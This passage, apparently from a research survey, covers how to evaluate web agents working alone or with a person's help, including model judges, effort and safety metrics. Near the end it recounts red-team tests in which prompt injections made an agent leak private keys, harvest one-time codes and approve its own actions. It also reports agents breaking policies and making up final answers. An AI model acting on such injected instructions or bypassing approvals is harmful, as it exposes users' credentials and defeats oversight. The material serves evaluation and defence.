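Xue and colleagues built a model judge called WebJudge for Online-Mind2Web. It extracts the task's key requirements, such as a location and a minimum rating, scores each screenshot for relevance, and then decides whether the agent succeeded from the most relevant screenshots and the list of actions. It ignores the agent's final answer because agents often make things up there. With o4-mini as the model, WebJudge's verdicts matched human judgments on 85.7% of runs, and its estimates of the agents' success rates were off by 3.8 percentage points on average.

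Later judges score higher in their makers' own tests. *WebRetriever* (2026) introduces NavEval, which also examines the browser's requests to the website. These can show whether the agent applied a date filter. The Universal Verifier of Rosset and colleagues writes a list of criteria before examining the run, then selects the screenshots most relevant to each.

| Judge (underlying model) | Tested by | Online-Mind2Web runs | Agreement with people |
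|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | Xue and colleagues | six agents | 85.7% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | Rosset and colleagues | 106 runs of one agent | 64% |
| WebJudge (GPT-5.2) | Rosset and colleagues | the same 106 runs | 74% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | Rosset and colleagues | the same 106 runs | 88% |
| NavEval (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | *WebRetriever* | three agents | 97.0% |

WebJudge's agreement fell from 85.7% to 64% between tests with different agents, raters and rating instructions, so a single agreement figure is weak evidence of a judge's general accuracy. The 88% also needs care, because the reported error rates imply that only about one in six of the 106 runs had succeeded. A judge that marked every run as a failure would have reached roughly 85%. Kappa is more informative here. It was 0.58 for the Universal Verifier and 0.26 for WebJudge with o4-mini, while human raters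 reached 0.53–0.57 with one another. NavEval's 97.0% is the highest figure, but it used a newer model than the WebJudge versions in the same comparison, so its better method may not explain the whole difference.

*TimeWarp* (2026) reports 98.5% agreement between its judge and people on 200 runs, and attributes this to tasks that leave little room for interpretation. Judges also differ in whether they more often pass failed runs or fail successful ones. In *StructAgent* (2026), a judge modelled on WebJudge agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs, wrongly passing 7 and wrongly failing 14. In the test by Rosset and colleagues, WebJudge with o4-mini wrongly passed 40% of the failed runs.

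If a judge makes errors at the same rates in both modes, they shrink the measured gap. With *m* as the share of successful runs that the judge wrongly fails, and *f* as the share of failed runs that it wrongly passes:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − *m* − *f*)

The Universal Verifier's error rates were 31% and 8%, which would reduce a true gap of 30 points in success rate to a measured gap of about 18. WebJudge's error rates with o4-mini were 12% and 40%, which would reduce the same gap to about 14.

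### Why judges should not know the mode

Judging errors are worse when their rates differ between the modes, because they can create a gap where none exists. Suppose half the runs succeed in each mode and the judge recognises every success, but wrongly passes 10% of failed agent-only runs and 40% of failed hybrid runs. The measured success rates would be 55% for agent-only runs and 70% for hybrid runs.

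There are reasons to expect such a difference. A human judge who knows that a person helped may assume that the person would have noticed a wrong date. Model judges can be biased even if they aren't told which mode the agent ran in. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that model judges on AppWorld treated longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success, and a run with a request for help and a takeover may well look longer and more complex.

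Human raters also change their verdicts when given extra information. Rosset and colleagues first asked raters to judge runs independently, then showed them the Universal Verifier's reasoning. The raters reversed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Many reversals were probably corrections, since the verifier had found errors the raters had missed. But a researcher who showed raters this reasoning for only one mode would hold that mode to a stricter standard.

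*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* used blind judging, so the judge did not know which model had produced an answer or how that model had been trained. A researcher comparing modes can give the judge the task and the end state, but leave out requests for help, chat messages and the record of who controlled the browser. The mode is harder to hide in a full recording. The person who took over should not judge the run. A program that checks the stored data does not need blinding.

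### Runs that never finish

A hybrid run can also use up its steps before it produces anything to judge. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on planning trips, writing the related-work section of a research paper and analysing tables of data. The agents worked alone or with a user simulated by GPT-4o, which had extra information about the task. Each run had a limit of 30 steps. The researchers recorded how often runs delivered a result and separately rated the quality of those results from 0 to 1.

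Agents that worked with the user tended to produce fewer results but better ones. The last column below shows average quality on the travel tasks, counting an undelivered plan as zero. In the "with planning" versions, the agent first decides whether to act, send a message or wait.

| Travel planning | Delivered | Quality when delivered | Quality over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 87.3% | 0.591 | 0.52 |
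| GPT-4o and user, with planning | 73.5% | 0.667 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 99.0% | 0.577 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and user | 67.7% | 0.653 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and user, with planning | 94.1% | 0.682 | 0.64 |

GPT-4o does better with the user than alone, but slightly worse once missing plans are counted. For Claude, the result depends on the version of the agent. The pattern also did not hold for data analysis, where GPT-4o without the planning step delivered fewer and worse results with the user than alone.

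The step limit and the simulated user affect whether a session delivers a result. When 99 real people worked with the GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions, every session delivered one. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the participants' efforts to finish the task.

Quality among completed tasks can rise even if nobody does better work. Suppose an agent working alone finishes 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and gets 45 of the easy ones and 15 of the hard ones right. In hybrid mode it is equally accurate on each type of task, but coordination uses up steps, and it runs out of them on 40 of the hard tasks. The share of completed tasks it gets right rises from 60% (60 of 100) to 80% (48 of 60), even though it gets 12 fewer tasks right.

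| | Finished | Correct | Correct among finished | Correct among all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-only mode | 100 | 60 | 60% | 60% |
| Hybrid mode | 60 | 48 | 80% | 48% |

Hybrid mode appears 20 points better among finished tasks because it left most of the hard ones unfinished. Over all tasks, it is 12 points worse. To calculate a success rate, researchers should include every run that started, count unfinished runs as failures, and set the same limits in both modes. Scoring unfinished runs as zero is more debatable for graded quality, since a missing travel plan may do less damage than one with the wrong dates. Researchers should therefore also report the delivery rate and the quality of delivered work separately.

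### Absolute gain, relative gain and fewer failures

The difference between two success rates can be described in several ways. AgentBay's success rate on CAPTCHAs rose from 64% to 95%, an absolute gain of 31 percentage points and a relative gain of 48% (31/64). Its failure rate fell from 36% to 5%, a relative reduction of 86% (31/36). All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees "48%" without the original rates may well mistake it for percentage points.

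The relative measures depend heavily on the starting point:

| Change in success rate | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 10 points | 100% | 11% |
| 64% to 95% | 31 points | 48% | 86% |
| 80% to 90% | 10 points | 12.5% | 50% |

A weak agent can show a very large relative gain because its success rate starts low. In the CowPilot test, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate rose from 4% to 81%, a relative gain of more than 1,900%. The absolute gain is usually the most useful figure for someone deciding whether to have a person available to help, because it gives the number of extra successes per 100 tasks. The reduction in failures is informative when each failure has serious consequences. Readers can calculate all three measures if a report gives both success rates.

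### Success over repeated runs

A success rate normally describes a single run. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each run of a task, and the runs are independent, then:

- single-run success = *p*
- success in at least one of *k* runs = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*
- success in all *k* runs = *p*^*k*

If the agent succeeds on a single run with probability *p* = 0.64, then in three independent runs it succeeds at least once 95% of the time and in all three 26% of the time. AgentBay's hybrid result for CAPTCHAs is also 95%, so three independent attempts by the agent alone would match one run with a person available, if the website allows three attempts.

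Independence is a strong assumption, because an average of 64% can come from very different agents:

| Agent with 64% average success | At least one of 3 | All 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 64% on every task | 95% | 26% |
| 98% on half the tasks, 30% on the other half | 83% | 48% |
| Always succeeds on 64% of tasks, never on the rest | 64% | 64% |

Retrying does not help the last agent, because it fails only on tasks it cannot do. A person could help it much more than they could help the first agent. Researchers have to run each task several times to tell these cases apart. If *c* of *n* runs of a task succeed, the estimated chance that *k* runs all succeed is the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With 3 successes in 5 runs, there are 10 possible pairs of runs. Three pairs contain two successes and one contains two failures, so the estimated chance is 30% that both runs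 succeed and 90% that at least one does. Averaging these estimates over tasks gives the overall figure.

The choice between the measures depends on the lasting effects of a failed run. Success in at least one run is a reasonable measure for finding a fact, if the user can recognise the right answer. It is misleading for the hotel booking, because if the first attempt books the wrong room, a correct second attempt leaves the user with two rooms. Success in all runs is closer to what somebody needs when they delegate the same job every week.

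Resetting the website between repeated hybrid runs does not erase what the person learned in earlier ones. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, people reached 66.4% on their cold attempts and 75.0% on their warm ones. Assigning a different person to each run keeps this practice effect out of the results, but the results then also vary with who is helping.

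## Measuring human effort

A web agent in hybrid mode could reach the same 95% success rate with a person who makes one ten-second correction per task or with one who watches every click and does the hardest part of each task. In the second case, the person might have finished sooner without the agent.

Human effort is the time and attention the person spends, including watching, switching and waiting. Studies mostly report clicks and takeovers, which browser logs record well. The logs capture little of the person's attention, which is often the larger part of the effort.

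### Frequency, intensity and handbacks

Huq, Wang and colleagues define several measures precisely in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. Their collection of recordings, CowCorpus, contains 400 runs. Half are on standard tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and half are on tasks that the 20 participants chose themselves. The agent was GPT-4o, running in CowPilot.

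An intervention is an unbroken series of actions by the person. For each user, the researchers pool all runs and calculate:

- frequency = interventions / all actions
- intensity = human actions / agent actions
- position = the average, over all human actions, of (the action's place in the run / the length of the run)
- handback rate = interventions after which the agent acts again / all interventions

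Suppose a run has ten actions. The agent takes the first four, the person takes two, the agent takes three more, and the person takes the last. The person intervenes twice, so the frequency is 2/10, or 20%. The person takes three actions and the agent takes seven, so the intensity is 3/7, or 43%. The person's actions come fifth, sixth and tenth, so their average position is 7/10, or 0.7. The agent acts again after one of the two interventions, so the handback rate is 50%.

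A high handback rate does not always mean the agent did more work. CowPilot treats the agent's "finished" signal as an action, so a person who completes an entire booking and then lets the agent send that signal may count as having handed back control.

CowCorpus gives these averages per run:

| Tasks | Agent actions | Human actions | Agent time | Human time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
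| Standard | 7.1 | 1.6 | 93.1 s | 23.9 s | 117.0 s |
| Own choice | 6.1 | 0.9 | 71.7 s | 13.8 s | 85.5 s |

The paper's overall totals do not match this table. With 200 runs of each type, the table's averages work out to about 2,640 agent actions and 500 human actions, but the text reports 2,748 and 1,476. The agent figures are close, while the reported human total is nearly three times the table's and would raise the human share of all actions from 16% to 35%. The table seems more reliable, because the data used to train the team's prediction models contain only about one step with an intervention for every seven without. The larger human total may include raw clicks or discarded attempts, but the paper does not explain it.

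The four measures are also the basis for the hands-off, collaborative, hands-on and takeover groups. Some of these groups are based on very few events. In the data for the prediction models, takeover users have only 11 intervention steps out of 131, and hands-on users have 37 out of 296. A user with a low intervention frequency may have let the agent finish, or may have taken over late and completed the task by hand. The handback rate helps distinguish these cases.

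### Why the share of steps misleads

In the CowPilot test, people took 1.14 of the 7.50 steps in an average run with GPT-4o. Huq, Wang and colleagues correctly report this as 15.2% of the steps. They conclude that the agent greatly eases human effort, but the percentage of steps people took doesn't measure their share of the effort.

The main omission from the count of human steps is the time people spend watching the agent. CowPilot gives them at most five seconds to object to each action it proposes, so they have to keep watching. At 6.36 agent steps per run, they spend up to 32 seconds checking proposals, plus the time the model takes to produce them.

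Steps also differ in difficulty. Dismissing a pop-up and working out why a search returned the wrong orders can each end in a single click. In CowCorpus, human actions on standard tasks took about 15 seconds on average, presumably including a good deal of reading and thinking.

The human share also falls when the agent wastes steps. If GPT-4o had scrolled up and down ten more times per run, the share would have dropped from 15.2% to 6.5%, even though the person would have done the same work and probably watched for longer.

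Comparing human steps with the human-only baseline avoids this last problem. People working alone needed 9.93 steps per task. With Llama 3.1 8B they still took 4.15, a saving of about 5.8, while with GPT-4o they saved about 8.8. They intervened more often with Llama than with GPT-4o (1.15 times per task against 0.73), and each intervention was longer (about 3.6 steps against 1.6). Counting only interventions would miss much of the difference between the two models.

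### Time spent watching and switching

Time measures human effort better than steps do, provided that it includes the time a person spends watching the agent. On standard tasks in CowCorpus, the person controlled the browser for 23.9 of 117.0 seconds, or 20% of the run. But Huq, Wang and colleagues also note that users had to monitor the agent continuously. If they did, the run took up their attention for all 117 seconds. When asked whether they had finished faster than they would have without the agent, participants gave an average rating of 4.05 on a seven-point scale, which is neutral.

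Even 117 seconds can be too low, because it covers only the submitted attempt and participants could try each task up to three times. Twenty submitted runs of average length total about 34 minutes, while participants took 60 to 90 minutes for the whole exercise. Failed attempts do not account for the entire difference, because participants also had to choose tasks and write requests.

Robotics researchers faced the same problem earlier. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction effort is mostly mental, and that an observer cannot tell whether someone is concentrating on a robot or daydreaming. One of their solutions is to give the user a second task and measure how much of it they complete, since they should get more done when the robot needs less attention.

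In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had thirty people solve arithmetic problems while a computer-use agent copied scores into a spreadsheet, with two deliberate errors in each column. The participants also did both tasks by hand. In each eight-minute session, they earned 3 points for each correct spreadsheet entry and 1 for each arithmetic problem solved, and lost 12 for each wrong entry. The versions with an agent differed in how participants could follow its progress.

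| Setting | Total score | Switches | Monitoring per switch | Approximate share of session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks by hand | 115 | – | – | – |
| Agent with chat window | 148 | 13.3 | 12.8 s | 36% |
| Agent with chat and short text summaries | 139 | 11.7 | 10.5 s | 25% |
| Agent with Sidekick's colours, images and spoken summaries | 162 | 12.5 | 8.6 s | 22% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, assuming that each switch was one visit to the agent. It leaves out glances at the small status window, because the software recorded only which window was active. Monitoring may therefore have taken more than a quarter of the session even with the better displays. The differences in switching and monitoring time were not statistically significant.

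Participants still scored higher with the agent than by hand, by 29% with the ordinary chat window and 41% with Sidekick, although the gain with text summaries was not significant. They also rated their workload lower, at 53–56 on a 100-point scale compared with 64 by hand, but one participant complained that "monitoring becomes an extra task". How much scores rose depends on the scoring rules, since Chang and colleagues chose the 12-point penalty to make people check the agent without discouraging them from using it.

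Outside such an experiment, people may not keep watching the agent. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 people who used agents to build small web applications or generate videos. With the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds. Participants left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time on other tabs. In separate interviews, 12 regular users of agents said that staying felt like wasted time, while leaving broke their concentration and sometimes kept them away longer than they had intended.

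The waits were about as long as the 93 seconds of agent time in an average standard run in CowCorpus, although the tasks were not browser tasks. Pu and colleagues also tested a side chat in which users could discuss the task while the agent worked. With the chat, participants left during only 7 of 63 waits but reported a higher mental workload, so fewer departures did not mean less effort.

The interface can also make it harder to watch the agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and thirteen said they had to infer why it made its choices.

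### A cost model for one run

A simple model combines these costs:

human time = *P* + *W* + *k* × (*n* + *c* + *a* + *h*)

*P* is the time needed to write the request and check the result, and *W* is the time spent watching. The person steps in *k* times. Each time, they spend *n* seconds noticing the problem and switching to the browser, *c* regaining context, *a* acting and *h* handing back control.

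This example uses a run like the average standard one in CowCorpus, with 93 seconds of agent work and 24 seconds of human action in a single intervention. In one case the person watches throughout, and in the other they do something else until the agent asks for help. All times other than the 93 and 24 seconds are assumptions.

| Component | Watching throughout | On call |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the request and checking the result | 20 s | 20 s |
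| Watching | 93 s | 0 s |
| Noticing and switching | 0 s | 5 s |
| Regaining context | 0 s | 15 s |
| Acting | 24 s | 24 s |
| Handing back | 5 s | 5 s |
| **Human time** | **142 s** | **69 s** |

Being on call halves the human time, even though the intervention itself takes longer. Timing only the person's actions would give 24 seconds in both cases. If AgentBay's 5–8 seconds for closing an ad cover only the person's actions, the total human time per takeover could be several times higher.

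The model counts a second of watching the same as a second of acting, which is debatable. Somebody who can answer messages while glancing at the agent loses less than 93 seconds of useful time. The model also leaves out delay, because a person who is busy elsewhere gives the agent no attention while it waits ten minutes for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) penalizes interruption, answering and delay separately. In that paper's model, an agent can withdraw a question if it finds the answer itself, but the notification has already interrupted the person.

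The on-call case also assumes that the agent asks at the right moment. Huq, Wang and colleagues used CowCorpus to train models that predict when a user will intervene. In tests on recorded runs, their two general models each caught only about 22% of actual interventions. Even so, when an agent used such predictions to decide when to involve the user, 16 people rated it 5.25 out of 7 on average for saving time, compared with 4.05 for the original system. These ratings reflect perceived speed, and only four of the 16 people had used both versions.

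### When hybrid mode saves time

The person could instead do the task alone. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, people took a median of 75.7 seconds on their first attempt at a task on an unmodified website, and 32.3 seconds when they repeated it immediately. The tasks differ from those in CowCorpus, but the times give a plausible scale. Compared with doing a task alone in 76 seconds, being on call saves the person 7 seconds and watching throughout adds 66.

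Failed runs can easily cancel a saving of 7 seconds. Let *H* be the human time per hybrid run, *D* the time needed to do the task oneself, and *p* the success rate in hybrid mode. If the person notices every failure and redoes the task by hand, hybrid mode saves time when:

*H* + (1 − *p*) × *D* < *D*, or *H* < *p* × *D*

The same condition applies if the agent retries until it succeeds, provided that attempts are independent and each takes the same human time. The expected human time is then *H*/*p*, which must be less than *D*.

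| Situation | Alone (*D*) | Hybrid (*H*) | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short task, on call, one request | 76 s | 69 s | 91% |
| Short task, watching throughout | 76 s | 142 s | Impossible |
| Short task the person has just done, on call | 32 s | 69 s | Impossible |
| Ten-minute task, on call, three requests | 600 s | 167 s | 28% |

Hybrid mode is most useful on long tasks with few interruptions. On short tasks, the person may spend as long explaining and checking the work as they would have spent doing it themselves. If they watch the agent throughout, they can save time only if it works faster than they would, although a user might accept a slower agent because watching is less tiring than doing the task.

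The threshold rises when failures have to be undone. If a failed run of the short task books the wrong hotel room and cancelling it takes another two minutes, the threshold rises from 91% to about 96%. Skipping the final check would save a few seconds, but it is risky because so many runs that agents declare finished have failed. The model also overstates human performance by assuming that people working alone always succeed. In the study that the 76-second figure comes from, people passed only 76.4% of first attempts on unmodified websites.

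There is a third option, which is to let the agent run alone, check the result and redo the failures by hand. Being on call saves time over this option only if the interventions take less time than the redoing they prevent:

*k* × (*n* + *c* + *a* + *h*) < (hybrid success rate − agent-only success rate) × *D*

With GPT-4o in CowPilot, people intervened 0.73 times per task and the success rate rose from 48% to 95%. At 49 seconds per intervention, they would spend about 36 seconds per task helping the agent. If a task takes 76 seconds by hand, the additional successes would also save them about 36 seconds per task on average. Even a gain of 47 percentage points in success might therefore save the user no time. The two results match partly by chance, because the calculation combines figures from several studies, and the comparison would shift towards hybrid mode if failures were hard to undo.

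### One person and several agents

Being on call is useful only if the person can do something else in the meantime, such as supervising other agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of users of OpenAI's Codex, a tool used mainly for programming, managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. Mozannar and colleagues had participants run three web tasks at the same time in Magentic-UI, but their study was qualitative and does not establish how much attention each extra task took.

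Olsen and Goodrich's measure of how many robots one person can operate, called fan-out, applies here too. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then has to spend on it:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

In the on-call example, the agent works alone for 93 seconds and needs 69 seconds of human time, so fan-out is 162/69, or about 2.3. If the person watches throughout, neglect time is zero and fan-out is 1. Supervising a second agent fills time the person would otherwise have spent waiting, but each task still requires 69 seconds of human time.

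The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the person responds at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that a drone spends waiting, either because the operator is busy with another one or because they have not noticed the problem:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each web agent waits an average of 40 seconds per task, fan-out in the example falls from 2.3 to about 1.9, so one person can no longer handle two agents. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulations, including waiting time reduced the predicted number of drones one operator could handle by up to 67%, mainly because operators did not notice that a drone needed them. The number fell by 36% even when the system was highly automated and involved the operator only in exceptions. A web agent waiting behind another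 window is just as easy to overlook, although combat drones differ greatly from web agents and a delayed purchase usually does less harm.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Two agents that each need 69 seconds out of every 162 would keep a person busy 85% of the time. By that standard, the person in the example should supervise one agent and use the remaining time for less urgent work.

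Agents that share a person can also delay one another. For example, one agent may ask a question it could have answered by searching old emails while another waits for a password. Wang and colleagues show that ranking questions by considering each agent separately does not always produce the best order. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, since the person can answer while it continues.

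In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a policy that accounts for how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced total cost by an average of 18–31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. Total cost includes delay and searching, so the person's own effort may not fall by the same amount. The model also assigns an answer the same cost whichever agent the person dealt with last. In practice, each additional agent gives the person more to remember, and Olsen and Goodrich expect interaction effort to rise with the number of robots.

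## Measuring safety and the quality of supervision

A web agent can book the right hotel room and still do something its user would object to, such as failing to untick a box that lets the hotel pass the guest's details to advertisers. A check of the stored booking would count the run as a success. Measuring human effort would not reveal the problem either, because a person who overlooks the box spends as long watching the run as one who notices it.

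Safety is often the main reason for keeping a person involved, but that person may still miss harm. A comparison of the two modes therefore has to measure the agent's requests and the person's decisions as well as the harm.

### Safety outcomes

A safety outcome records whether a run caused harm or broke a rule, regardless of whether the agent finished the task. Four kinds matter most for web agents:

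- Unauthorised action: the agent buys, sends, deletes or agrees to something without the user's permission.
- Disclosure: the agent gives private data, such as a phone number or a password, to a recipient the user did not approve.
- Rule breach: the agent violates a stated rule, such as a ban on opening financial reports.
- Unsafe success: the agent reaches the requested end state through any of these.

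Irreversibility mainly affects how serious a breach is. An irreversible action is not necessarily a breach, since a user may want a non-refundable room. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, largely by how hard they are to undo. Drafting an email is fully reversible, sending one to a customer is hard to reverse, and moving funds is irreversible. Reporting breaches by class would prevent a wrong payment from counting the same as a wrong draft.

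Safety measures also need a category for runs that fail without doing harm. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures, classifies every run as successful, safe but incomplete, or unsafe. A web agent that stops before a payment it has no permission to make is safe but incomplete. In hybrid mode, a person can authorise the payment and turn the run into a success. Stopping an agent that was about to pay the wrong company would raise the success rate by the same amount, but it is a different benefit because it prevents harm.

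An agent should leave a task unfinished when the only way to complete it breaks a rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents stop in such cases or break the rule. It makes the agents persistent, as developers often do for long unattended runs, because tests without persistence may understate how often agents break rules. A comparison that includes only tasks with a permitted solution would not show whether agents stop when they should.

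### Counting only rule-abiding completions

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, combine success and safety in one score. Their benchmark has 375 tasks in three business applications and attaches 3,057 rules to them. An agent may have to ask before deleting a customer record, for example, or keep a new code repository private even if the user wants it public. The main score is completion under policy:

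completion under policy = tasks completed without any rule breach / all tasks

Three agents built on GPT-4o completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without a breach. About 38% of the completed tasks therefore involved at least one breach.

| Agent | Completed | Completed within the rules | Share of completions within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% | 59% |
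| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |

WebVoyager looks safest in the last column because, according to Levy and colleagues, it was a weak agent that seldom got far enough into a task for the rules to apply. A low breach rate is therefore informative only alongside the completion rate.

The score is generous in one respect, because it counts a task as a success if any of three attempts succeeds, even if an earlier attempt deleted a customer record. When all three attempts had to succeed without breaking a rule, the best agent scored 5%.

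The number of rules also affects the score. Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active rule to 7.1% on tasks with the most, although ordinary completion hardly changed. Some decline is inevitable, because an agent that keeps each rule 97% of the time, independently of the others, would keep all of them 74% of the time with ten rules and 54% with twenty. Scores from benchmarks with different numbers of rules are therefore not directly comparable.

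The benchmark also reports a risk ratio, which divides the number of breaches of one kind by the number of rules of that kind. The published ratios are hard to reproduce. For example, AgentWorkflowMemory breached consent rules 37 times, and the benchmark has 322 such rules, which would give a ratio of 11.5%, but the paper reports 0.44%. The breach counts seem safer to use.

Newer benchmarks separate compliance from completion more clearly. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management software, agents broke no prohibitions in 91.2% of 2,640 runs on tasks that had them. Most failures on these tasks came from unfinished work. This suggests better compliance than in the older benchmark, but the 91.2% includes runs in which the agent achieved little, while the 38% covers only completed tasks.

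*NOMOS* (2026) tests a gate that checks an agent's proposed actions against written policies. The gate could reduce breaches just by stopping the agent from acting, so the paper also reports the number of changes the agent made per run, the number of runs that passed despite a breach, and the number that passed without one. The same figures would show whether a cautious person in hybrid mode was preventing harm or mostly blocking the agent's work.

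### Missed and needless requests

An agent misses a request when it goes ahead but should have asked the person, and makes a needless request when it asks but should have gone ahead. Suppose three agents face the same 100 decisions, 20 of which call for a request. The selective agent asks 30 times, and 15 of its requests are justified.

| Agent | Missed requests | Needless requests | Correct decisions |
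|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Always asks | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Asks selectively | 5 | 15 | 80 |

The agent that never asks makes as many correct decisions as the selective one, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. It is better to report the share of necessary requests an agent fails to make and the share of its requests that are needless. For the selective agent, these are 25% (5 of 20) and 50% (15 of 30).

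Which agent is better depends on how bad each type of error is. If a missed request is ten times as bad as a needless one, the selective agent has a weighted error total of 65, compared with 80 for always asking and 200 for never asking. If a missed request is more than 13 times as bad, always asking has the lowest total, provided that the person still examines every request.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 production agent systems let people approve or reject individual actions. They argue that frequent prompts, which can number in the dozens for a single coding task, lead users to press "OK" automatically. Their main evidence is that people clicked through more than 90% of certain browser security warnings. The rate may differ for agent requests, but needless ones could plausibly make people less careful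 with those that matter.

Researchers also have to decide which requests are necessary. *DelegationBench* (2026) uses pairs of scenarios that differ in one respect, such as whether the agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. It separates asking for permission from asking for a missing fact, because they need different fixes. Three computer-science students labelled all 156 scenarios. A majority agreed on a label for 149, but apparently not for the other seven, even though the students had similar backgrounds.

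Ordinary users probably differ more. When Magentic-UI's developers interviewed 12 people who had tried the system, six thought it should not need approval to add an item to a shopping cart. Two others preferred more approvals than were strictly necessary. One user may welcome a request that another finds needless, so researchers should set the user's preferences before the run.

Agents ask many questions of doubtful value. *iPrefBench* (2026) gave phone agents tasks with missing details, some of which they could infer from the user's history. Depending on the agent, 23% to 40% of the questions were unnecessary. Of 609 questions in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Many of the 53% may still have been legitimate, because agents often sought confirmation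 when the user had asked to review an action first.

A justified question does not guarantee a useful answer. In one example from *PersonaCUABench*, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and every run failed. Counting the agent's question as a successful request for help would have hidden these failures.

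Part of the benefit of human approval may also come from the pause itself rather than the person's judgment. *SEAM* (2026) rebuilt the exact state of computer-use agents just before they committed to an action. The agent then either continued as usual or first had to state whether it should submit or stop. The question reduced harmful confirmations by 5–12 percentage points and lowered completion of harmless tasks by less than 3 points. A comparison of human approval with agent-only mode should therefore include an agent that has to ask itself whether to proceed at the same moments.

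The question reduced harmful confirmations by 17–27 points when the relevant fact was on the page under review, but had almost no effect when the agent had read that fact several steps earlier in an email. A person who sees only the final page could miss the same fact, so a fair test of approval should record what the approval request shows the person.

### Safeguards under attack

Magentic-UI's developers wrote 24 adversarial scenarios to test how their system responds to attempted misuse: four direct requests for risky actions, seven attempts at social engineering, twelve prompt injections and one instruction to open the agent's own interface and approve its plans. A prompt injection is text in a file or web page that tries to give the agent new instructions, for example to find and reveal a private security key.

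None of the attacks succeeded in the default configuration, which had several safeguards active at once. The user had to approve new plans and risky actions. The agents ran in isolated containers without access to the user's files, and the browser had no saved logins. The system also blocked access to its own interface.

The outcomes show how much the test relied on requests:

| What happened | Scenarios |
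|---|---|
| The agent made a new plan and waited for approval | 15 |
| The agent asked permission, and isolation would have prevented harm even after approval | 3 |
| The agent acted without asking, but isolation prevented harm | 1 |
| The agent ignored the attack or left the site | 4 |
| The system blocked access | 1 |

In the largest group, the test ended when the agent asked for approval. No person reviewed the plans, so the test provides little evidence about human judgment. The developers argue that isolation would have protected sensitive resources even if a person had approved a bad plan.

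When the developers disabled the safeguards, the social-engineering attacks still failed, but prompt injections succeeded after the developers varied the wording. The agent revealed private keys, created a new access key for an online account, searched email for one-time codes and approved its own actions. This shows that the safeguards mattered as a group. Measuring how much approval contributes would require switching it on and off separately from isolation, with equally persistent attacks each time. Even zero failures in 24 scenarios would leave considerable uncertainty about the true failure rate.

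### Supervising an agent among dark patterns

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* provides more direct evidence on human judgment. Dark patterns are interface designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked consent box or a button that leads somewhere unexpected. The researchers built 16 websites with one pattern each. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight.

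The study simulated supervision by showing participants recordings of Operator, which they could pause. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement. Participants could not take over the browser to correct a mistake.

In the paper's table, participants avoided dark patterns more often under supervision in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. The paper's text says they were less likely to fall for dark patterns under supervision in 14 tasks, which is correct only if the four ties are included. Avoidance in those four was 100% in both conditions, so supervision could not have improved it.

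On average, people avoided the pattern 72% of the time alone and 85% when supervising. Each rate comes from only about 11 people, so some differences amount to one participant. The gains were larger for bad defaults, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%, and for trick questions, where it rose from 45% to 82%.

It is less clear that the supervisors caused these gains. The researchers had already run Operator on the same websites without a human supervisor. It avoided 11 patterns and paused to ask the user on the other five. Grouping the later results by this behaviour is revealing:

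| Operator without supervision | Patterns | Avoidance, people alone | Avoidance, people supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the pattern | 11 | 90% | 98% |
| Paused to ask the user | 5 | 33% | 54% |

If the recordings showed the same behaviour, supervisors could avoid the first 11 patterns by letting the video play. On the other five, they had to decide for themselves, and they accepted the manipulative option nearly half the time. For forced registration, which misleads users into thinking they need an account, avoidance fell from 40% when the agent acted alone to 25% under supervision.

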